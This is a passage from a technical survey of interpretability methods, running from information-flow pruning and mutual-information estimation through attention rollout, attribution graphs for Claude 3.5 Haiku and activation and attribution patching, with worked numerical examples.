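1 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a) bits

For example, an accuracy of 80 percent implies at least 0.28 bits. The conditional information is the estimate with the neuron minus the estimate without it.

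One set of networks used artificial data in which two of three features were biased. Two more sets predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. The researchers selected records so that two thirds of the men had high incomes and two thirds of the women had low ones. A fourth set distinguished the handwritten digits 4 and 9 from 5 and 8, with odd or even as the protected attribute. The researchers trained 100 networks of each kind from different starting weights and removed each connection separately.

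The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow and the resulting fall in bias or accuracy, where bias is how well the output reveals the protected attribute. The values run from the earliest connections tested to the last. For the digits, the researchers left out the connections from the pixels.

| Data | Hidden neurons | Flow about the attribute and fall in bias | Flow about the label and fall in accuracy |
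|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 3 | 0.47, 0.03 | 0.35, 0.20 |
| Census, smaller network | 3 | 0.52, 0.18 | 0.77, 0.11 |
| Census, larger network | 6 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 |

In the three smallest networks, flow predicts the effect of removal moderately well, except in the last layer. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest this is because two output neurons encode the same yes-or-no answer, so removing a connection to one leaves the other intact.

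For the digits, the relation almost disappears. The researchers attribute this to the network's size, since a single connection matters less in a larger network. However, they also used a faster estimator for the digits, which assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian and gave erratic results on the artificial data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network's size or the estimator is responsible. The flow on a connection includes its weight, but the researchers didn't report how well the weights alone predict the effect.

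Flow was still useful for choosing what to change. On the artificial data, the researchers gradually weakened the neurons or connections with the most flow about the attribute relative to flow about the label. On average, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. In the smaller census network, choosing by flow gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than choosing at random.

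### Information that is present but unused

The predictions are imperfect partly because a unit can carry information that later layers do not use. Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly correlated with the protected attribute but has outgoing weights of zero, so removing it does not affect the output. Similarly, eight channels in the simulated DNA network described earlier detected informative patterns that the network did not use.

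Later layers can also cancel information instead of leaving it unused. With a weight of −4 in the five-unit network, h1 and h2 each carry 1 bit about x2, but t = 2·x1 on all four inputs and so carries none. Removing h2 would give t = 2·(x1 + x2), which carries 1 bit about x2. If x2 were a protected attribute, pruning h2 to remove bias would introduce it instead.

A unit can also affect the response without carrying any flow about M. Suppose a ReLU unit adds M to a second signal W, which is independent of M. When W is 0, the unit passes M on, and when W is below −1, the unit is silent. W therefore controls whether M reaches the output, although it contains no information about M, even in combination with other signals. The path guarantee concerns what signals contain, so it does not identify every unit on which the response depends.

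Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations, have the same limitation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) asks a model whether an image contains a certain object and requests a one-word answer. It then trains probes on the representations behind that word to predict, among other things, the attributes of background objects that the question doesn't mention. A successful probe shows that this information is available in the representation, but finding out whether it affects the answer would require intervening.

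### Trivial values and difficult estimates

Exact mutual information has a more basic problem in ordinary networks, which have no randomness. It depends on whether a unit's value differs between inputs, not on how large the difference is. In the five-unit network, t carries no information about x2 when the weight is −4, but it carries a full bit when the weight is −3.99, even though x2 then changes t by only 0.01.

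*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that if the input X varies continuously, the mutual information between X and the output of any deep network is infinite. With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information between X and a hidden layer is usually a constant. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain that with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own activations, so the layer contains all the information in the dataset, whatever the network has learned.

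*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends this result to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small fraction instead of setting them to zero. An ordinary ReLU can map different inputs to zero, so the information in its output can change, but only in steps. In the example, t carries exactly 2 bits about the pair of inputs for every weight between −2 and −4.

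Earlier studies had reported varying values because they rounded the activations. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins and calculated the information from these. The estimates fell during training, which seemed to show that layers discard irrelevant information. Goldfeld and colleagues found that with smaller bins the estimates approach a constant 12 bits, the full information in the study's 4,096 inputs. The binned estimates had measured clustering, since more activations share a bin as training brings those for one class closer together.

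*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes more generally that the geometry such estimates describe depends on the chosen estimator. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still treats the problem as central to the debate about information in deep learning.

Information about a yes-or-no attribute is at most 1 bit, but a continuous activation can preserve all of it in tiny differences. The pruning study partly avoids this problem by counting only the information a classifier can extract, so its result depends on the classifier. A linear classifier did very poorly on the artificial data, where the relationship with the label was nonlinear.

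Another solution is to add noise, which hides small differences and makes the information finite. Goldfeld and colleagues trained digit classifiers with random noise added to every hidden neuron. The classifiers averaged 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) adds noise for the same reason and reports that removing it made predictions worse.

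Goldfeld and colleagues show that even with noise, the number of samples needed for estimation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. For one small network, their worst-case bound required 4 billion samples to keep the error within about 10 percent of the plotted range, although 4 million gave stable results in practice.

Abdelaleem (2025) finds in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that neural estimators can be reliable even with many measured variables, if the dependence runs through a few underlying factors. The proposed procedure adds consistency checks, bias correction and confidence intervals so that users can see when an estimate is untrustworthy.

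*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that no estimator is best in every setting. Simple nearest-neighbour methods remain unbeaten when the data have few dimensions, the mutual information is low and samples are small, but they fail on raw high-dimensional data. For one family of neural estimators, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

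The information between two neurons is relatively easy to estimate but misses cases like XOR. M-information flow includes these cases but requires estimates for whole sets of neurons. The number of sets of other neurons to check for each neuron grows from 32 in a layer of six neurons to 2¹²⁷ in a layer of 128.

### An information bottleneck for one input

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, use noise to measure information for a single input without having to estimate these joint distributions. They insert a layer, called an information bottleneck, into a trained image classifier and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. The new layer replaces each activation R with a mixture of signal and noise:

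Z = λ·R + (1 − λ)·ε

The noise ε is drawn from a normal distribution with the unit's own mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured over many images. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged. At λ = 0 only noise remains, which is in effect mean ablation with random variation around the mean.

The score of a unit measures how far the distribution of Z for this input is from pure noise. If the unit's activation is s standard deviations from its mean, the score in bits is

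log₂(1/(1 − λ)) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²·s² − 1) / (2·ln 2)

At λ = 0 the score is 0. At λ = 1/2 it is 0.64 bits for an activation one standard deviation from the mean and 2.08 bits for one three standard deviations away. As λ approaches 1, the noise disappears and the score grows without limit, consistent with its infinite value in the deterministic network.

The method then chooses a λ for each unit by minimising

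L = (classification loss) + β·(total information)

The first term keeps the class score high, and the second penalises every bit of information. The optimisation starts with λ at about 0.993 and takes ten steps, each with ten random draws of the noise. Summing the bits over channels at each position gives a map of the image. In an alternative version, the readout bottleneck, a second network learns to predict λ, so a new image needs no optimisation.

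The researchers used two tests to compare the maps with those from other methods on two classifiers. The degradation test works like Gibaru and Nyiri's faithfulness test, except that it replaces image tiles with a constant value instead of blurring them. The other test measures what share of the highest-scoring pixels lies inside a box around the object.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Object box, ResNet-50 | Object box, VGG-16 |
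|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Bottleneck, optimised for each image | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The version optimised for each image scores slightly better than the other methods on degradation and much better on locating objects. The degradation comparison slightly favours it, because Schulz and colleagues chose its settings by their degradation scores but used the recommended settings for the other methods. Its maps also changed when they randomised the classifier's last layer.

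A score of zero means that the classifier can make its prediction with only noise in that region. Schulz and colleagues state that the classifier might still use information from the region when there is no noise. For example, if an image shows two dogs, the method may discard one because the other is sufficient. Pruning to preserve a response has the same limitation.

The objective also rewards a high class score rather than one close to the original, so the method is poorly suited to finding inhibition. After optimisation, the predicted probability is usually close to 1, which the researchers take as a sign that the noise removed only evidence against the class.

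Schulz and colleagues consider bits an advantage because they allow comparisons between images and between models. But these comparisons are meaningful only if β and the layer that contains the bottleneck match, since the number of bits depends on both. A lower β lets more information through, and a high enough β removes everything, including the correct prediction. The number of bits is also an upper bound, because the calculation treats units as independent and so counts shared information more than once.

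Later work applied the method to other kinds of data. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, used it on the language model BERT, where it beat two other methods in degradation tests on four datasets. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) found that the readout version gave less clear and consistent maps than optimising for each example. However, optimising for each example is slower because every explanation needs its own optimisation, a drawback that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also notes.

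Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, examine the method on models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a text. The text takes the place of the class label, and the bottleneck keeps the parts of the image that help to match it. Even if the text doesn't describe the image, the method still highlights something, which they call a forced explanation. Their analysis shows that the objective rewards any statistical dependence between image and text, including accidental dependence from mismatched pairs.

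The remedy is to train a small additional network that estimates how reliable each image-text pair is. For an unreliable pair, the bottleneck adds more noise and puts less weight on matching the text. In the paper's examples, the maps are much weaker for complete mismatches. This suits a user who wants to know where the image shows what the text describes. However, the model also computes a score for a mismatched pair, and a blank map does not show which units produced that score.

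## Flow routes and attribution graphs in language models, from 2020

Researchers developed most earlier measures for networks in which each layer feeds the next through the same connections on every input. In a transformer, every layer adds to a shared running total that any later layer can use, and the connections between words change with the text. Researchers began tracing responses through this structure in 2020. The first methods used only attention weights, and later ones also used the vectors that attention moves and the learned features in those vectors.

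### The residual stream and attention

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a vector. In every layer, attention heads add information from other positions to this vector. A small network of neurons, called a feed-forward block or MLP, then adds an output computed only from the vector at that position. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

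Components only add to the stream, so its value at any point is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components at that position. Each component uses this sum after a normalisation step rescales it. A component can therefore affect any later one directly, which gives signals many more routes. In a model with 18 feed-forward blocks, a signal can pass through or bypass each block, so there are 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) routes at one position, not counting attention or individual neurons.

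An attention head first computes a score for each position s from which position q can receive information, then converts the scores to weights:

score(q, s) = (x_q·W_Q)·(x_s·W_K) / √d

α(q, s) = e^score(q, s) / Σᵣ e^score(q, r)

Here x_q and x_s are the vectors at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is the number of entries in each of the two vectors being multiplied, the query and the key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head adds Σ_s α(q, s)·x_s·W_V·W_O to the stream at q, where the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head transmits from each position. If the weights α stay fixed, this output is a linear function of the stream.

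### Attention rollout and attention flow

By a transformer's last layer, each position already contains information from other tokens. A high attention weight on a position in that layer therefore does not show which token the information behind a prediction came from. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input.

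Both methods average the weights over all heads in a layer, which gives a matrix W. To account for what a position keeps from the previous layer, they mix W equally with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the proportions along each path and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices of successive layers. Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers, with these attention weights:

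W₁ = [ 0.2  0.8 ; 0.6  0.4 ] and W₂ = [ 0.9  0.1 ; 0.5  0.5 ]

Each row belongs to the position that receives the information. Mixing in the identity matrix gives

A₁ = [ 0.6  0.4 ; 0.3  0.7 ] and A₂ = [ 0.95  0.05 ; 0.25  0.75 ]

The first row of A₂·A₁ gives each token's share of the final vector at the first position. Token 1's share is 0.95·0.6 + 0.05·0.3 = 0.585, and token 2's is 0.95·0.4 + 0.05·0.7 = 0.415.

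Attention flow treats the entries as capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass between a position and an input token. A path can carry only as much as the connection with the smallest capacity allows. For token 2, the path through the first position carries 0.4 and the path through the second carries 0.05, so the total flow is 0.45. In deeper models, paths share connections, so calculating the total requires a maximum-flow algorithm instead of addition.

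| Measure for the first position | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Attention flow | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The second layer's weights make token 2 look almost irrelevant because most of its information had already reached the first position in layer 1. The flow values add up to more than 1 because the method computes each one as if no other token used the connections.

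Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and each measure, averaged over 2,000 examples.

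| Layer | Raw attention | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Both methods clearly improve on raw attention in the higher layers, though raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as either. The result may not carry over to other models. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, the last-layer correlations with input gradients for a sentiment task were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the study did not compare its methods with relevance propagation or test them on benchmarks that define relevance independently of the network. It left attention flow out of its own experiments because the method was too slow.

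In models that generate text, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The first tokens are available to every later position, so both methods are biased toward them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting the weights for this.

A more basic problem is that attention weights leave out the vectors a head transmits. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show inhibition, and they are the same whichever output one wants to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* addresses the last problem by combining relevance and gradients for each head, which makes the map specific to a class. But it removes negative contributions, so it does not show inhibition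 either.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score the transmitted vectors themselves. Their graph has a node for the stream at each position after each block. Its edges are the vectors that join to form the node: the previous content of the stream, the output of the feed-forward block, and what each head brings from each position. If y = z₁ + … + z_m, the importance of the edge zⱼ depends on how close zⱼ is to the sum:

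proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method then builds the routes from the top down:

1. Start from the stream after the last layer, at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. Score every edge that enters this node and keep those above a threshold τ.
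3. Move to the nodes at the other ends of those edges and repeat until reaching the input.

For example, suppose the vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1) add up to y = (4, 1), so ‖y‖₁ = 5. Their distances from y are 2, 4 and 6, which gives proximities of 3, 1 and 0 and importances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third vector gets no importance because it points away from the sum, although removing it would change y to (4, 2).

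The measure therefore works poorly when terms cancel. In the five-unit network, the target's sum of 3 consists of 6 and −3. Both terms have a proximity of 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Such a division is unlikely for vectors with hundreds of entries, but strong opposing terms can still get scores of zero.

The "information" the method traces is vector proximity, which is unrelated to mutual information and has no value in bits. A component that adds the same large vector on every input can score highly, although its output carries no information about the input. The routes explain how the final vector formed. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) points out that the scores are therefore the same whichever next token one wants to explain.

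Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that earlier studies had found in GPT-2 small, which are subnetworks for particular tasks. Those studies used activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a contrasting text and measures the change in the output. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The contrasting text uses three different names instead of repeating one.

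The routes consisted largely of the attention heads that patching had identified, plus several that appeared on almost every example. These extra heads were equally common on the contrasting texts, so comparing the two sets of routes removed them. Extracting the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method. Faster approximations, such as attribution patching, were appearing at about the same time.

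In the other task, the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The original study used a start year ending in 01 as its contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads for this task remained just as important with 01, because the next number still has to be larger, but became less important with 00. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast. However, each contrast measures something different about the network, as each baseline does, and the results of their own comparison also changed with the contrast. The test also doesn't show whether the edges in a route are necessary for the prediction.

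Because the method needs no contrasting text, the researchers could run it on 1,000 ordinary sentences, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Heads that mainly bring information from the previous token and heads that combine the parts of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Some heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on general text, and a few mattered for addition but not subtraction.

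The routes also showed that the middle layers added almost nothing at the first full stop in a text, and that later positions used this full stop much like the special marker that opens a text. This happened even with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which does not end a sentence.

### Replacing neurons with features

Information flow routes treat a whole feed-forward block as one edge and do not show which neurons matter. Scoring the neurons separately would help only partly, because many are polysemantic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neurons with learned features that are easier to interpret, then builds an attribution graph showing how the features active on a single prompt affect one another and the output.

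The features come from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block from its input with only a few features active at a time. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the reconstructed output ŷ_ℓ are

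a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ}·a_k

The encoder matrix E_ℓ determines what activates each feature, and the decoder matrices D_{k→ℓ} determine what each feature adds. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

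To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model in three steps:

1. Replace each feed-forward block with the transcoder's features.
2. Add the difference between the block's true output and its reconstruction as a constant, called an error node.
3. Fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.

The result reproduces every activation and output of the original model on the given input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

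### Edges that add up exactly

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by its linear effect on the target's input:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The effect w(s→t) is the derivative of t's input with respect to a_s, with attention and normalisation held fixed. It combines all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and any number of attention heads. It excludes routes through other features, because those consist of separate edges.

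A feature's input, before JumpReLU, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The stream that reaches t is a sum of token vectors, feature outputs and errors. With the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, every step between a source and t is linear, so each term in this sum reaches t independently of the others. The input of t is the dot product of the stream with t's encoder vector, and the dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. Therefore

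input of t = Σ_s A(s→t)

For example, suppose that the two hidden units of the five-unit network are features, and that an error node also contributes to the target.

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| h2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |
| Input of t | | | 3.5 |

The edges from h1 and h2 equal their scores under gradient times activation. But the gradient is now exact for changes of any size, because no unit between the source and the target's input can switch on or off. Removing h2 raises t's input by 3, to 6.5. The target's own threshold still limits the effect of removing h1, as in the original network.

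### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and divide them by their total at each target. In the example, h1 gets 6/9.5 = 0.63, h2 gets 0.32 and the error node gets 0.05. If N is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

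The first term covers single edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On one prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes, while a 95 percent threshold kept 236.

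The shares are absolute values, so inhibition counts as much as excitation. A feature whose paths to the output cancel each other out therefore still has a high influence score, even though removing it might change the output little.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

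The researchers labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them and grouped those with similar roles. In the graph, features for Dallas excited features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excited features that promote the names of capitals. Both chains led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route, so the longer and shorter routes can both contribute to the answer.

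The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to negative multiples of their activations. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features promoting "Austin" but hardly affected the features promoting capitals. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features promoting capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the features promoting capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

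They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce California's capital. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions.

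The example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small part of the model's computation.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of prompts on which the transcoder, without error nodes or fixed attention, preserves the most likely next token | 50% |
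| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating it, on 20 prompts | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in the original and local replacement models, one layer after an intervention | about 0.8 |
| Normalised squared error of those changes | about 0.4 |

The 50 percent figure is for the 18-layer model, on prompts where it predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence. The correlation of 0.72 shows that influence is a useful guide to which features affect each other. Influence also predicted the effect of removing a feature on the output better than direct edges or activations did. But the agreement between the original and local replacement models gets much worse over several layers, so the predictions are least reliable for long chains.

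Some of the agreement between a graph and interventions follows from how the graph is built. Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output. Inhibiting A changes the residual stream in a known way, and with attention fixed, the direct effect on B follows almost automatically from the same weights that define the edge from A to B. The researchers therefore regard only the later effects, on C and the output, as a real test.

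The interventions also test the direction of an effect more than its size. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, chose the layers where the effect was largest, and often had to go well beyond setting a feature to zero. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6.

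Other groups can now build such graphs for models with public weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released a software library for this, described in *Circuit-Tracer*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer to apply the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes images and text.

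*DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, by replacing all 32 feed-forward blocks with transcoders, without error terms. On 512 prompts, the resulting images were qualitatively the same as the originals. *DifFRACT* takes this as evidence that the features are faithful enough for tracing circuits. However, matching outputs do not show that the two models produced them in the same way, and the same limitation applies to pathways selected by pruning.

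### What the graphs leave out

A transcoder can reproduce a model's activations through different steps from those the model uses. On an analogy that links Zagreb to Croatia and Copenhagen to Denmark, single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which also formed a mutually reinforcing chain with Denmark features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but it misses the reinforcing chain if the original model contains one.

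Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. In a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61 percent of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. With single-layer transcoders, only 37 percent traced back to the tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

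The graphs also include only active features, but a response may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining an answer about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the declining features were inactive, but they do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown person, "Michael Batkin".

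A graph that treats the attention weights as fixed can omit the most important step. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads drew on that token and not another. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model identified the right option.

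### Explaining the attention weights

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to address this. Before conversion to a weight, an attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these is linear in the stream. If the stream at position q contains features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and the stream at position s contains features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ, the score is

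score(q, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·bⱼ·(uᵢ·M·vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where M combines the matrices W_Q and W_K with any constant scaling. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers list them by size and examine the largest.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a small set of heads carried "Sally" forward. Their attention scores came partly from a general preference for names and partly from pairs of features that matched names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side at "Sally" made the model predict generic names for an aunt instead. In the multiple-choice example, the scores depended on features that mark an answer as correct. Moving these features to another option changed the model's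 answer.

These experiments explain more than the original graphs, but the method explains only a position's attention score. The position's attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. A position with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.95 if its only competitor scores 0, but 0.12 if the competitor scores 5. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

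Their method also loses the exact sums of the original graphs. The number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the researchers used residual-stream features at every layer, which leaves only one layer between connected features. As a result, edges that pass through a feed-forward block are no longer linear.

Other work has looked for simpler structure in attention scores. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional parts of token vectors that cause heads to connect particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components and finds that scores are high when query and key features align within those components. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and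 colleagues, 2026) provides an interactive tool for investigating individual heads.

Chen and colleagues trace attention without training any new features. Their method, UNPACK, starts with a component's contribution to the target token's logit and passes credit for it backwards. At each attention head, it divides the credit equally among the query, the key and the transmitted value, then divides each share among the earlier components that produced it. The credit can be positive or negative. The equal split is a choice, but the researchers report that their results are stable when they vary it.

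One experiment tested whether UNPACK recovers the known circuit in GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John. In this circuit, some heads copy a name to the output, and others suppress the repeated name by changing the copying heads' queries. Across 100 prompts, UNPACK always found the suppressing heads among the inputs to the copying heads' queries, with a median rank of 1. It found them among the key inputs only 48 percent of the time, with a median rank of 10. UNPACK therefore identified both which heads are involved and how they affect each other.

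A comparison with control prompts showed why such credit isn't the same as causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task, much like a constant bias. In layers 2 to 6, components of the known circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. The researchers therefore had to compare a component's credit on task and control prompts to find out whether it mattered for the task.

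## Estimating the effect of interventions, 2023 to 2026

Measuring a unit's causal effect requires changing the unit and running the model again. A large language model has too many units to do this for each one, so since 2023 researchers have developed fast ways to estimate the result.

### Activation patching and its cost

Activation patching uses two texts, an original on which the model shows the behaviour of interest and a reference text that differs from it in a controlled way. For example, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, asked a model to name the country of Barcelona in the original and the country of Beijing in the reference. To patch a unit, one reruns the original but replaces the unit's activation a with its value a′ on the reference text. The effect is

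L(a′) − L(a)

where L is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "Spain". To explain a hidden neuron, one can use that neuron's activation as L.

One can also patch in the other direction, inserting the original value into the reference run. In the five-unit network, suppose the original input is (1, 2), which gives t = 3, and the reference input is (0, 0), which makes every unit 0.

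| Unit | Reference value put into the original run | Original value put into the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | t falls from 3 to 0 | t rises from 0 to 6 |
| h2 | t rises from 3 to 6 | t stays at 0 |

The first direction tests whether the unit is necessary for the response, and the second tests whether the unit alone can restore it. The results differ because h1 and h2 interact at the target's threshold. For two units, averaging the results from the two directions gives the Shapley values found earlier, 4.5 for h1 and −1.5 for h2.

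Each patch requires a separate run. Counting each neuron once per token position, Kramár and colleagues find 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a text of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand runs per second, patching them all for a single pair of texts would take a month.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects together. If the rest of the computation stays fixed, L is a function of the unit's activation, and a first-order Taylor approximation gives

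L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a

The estimated effect of changing a unit's activation from its original value a to its reference value a′ is (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a. One forward pass on each text gives a and a′ for every unit, and one backward pass on the original text gives every gradient, so three passes replace billions of runs. If the reference value is zero, the estimate is the negative of gradient times activation.

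The method also works for edges, the connections between units. To patch an edge from u to v, one changes the value of u that v receives and leaves u's other connections unchanged. The estimate is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient with respect to v's input and, in the small network, by the connection's weight. The table uses (0, 0) as the reference.

| Patched | Estimated change in t | True change in t |
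|---|---|---|
| h1 | −6 | −3 |
| h2 | +3 | +3 |
| x2 | +2 | −1 |
| x2 → h1 only | −4 | −3 |
| x2 → h2 only | +6 | +3 |

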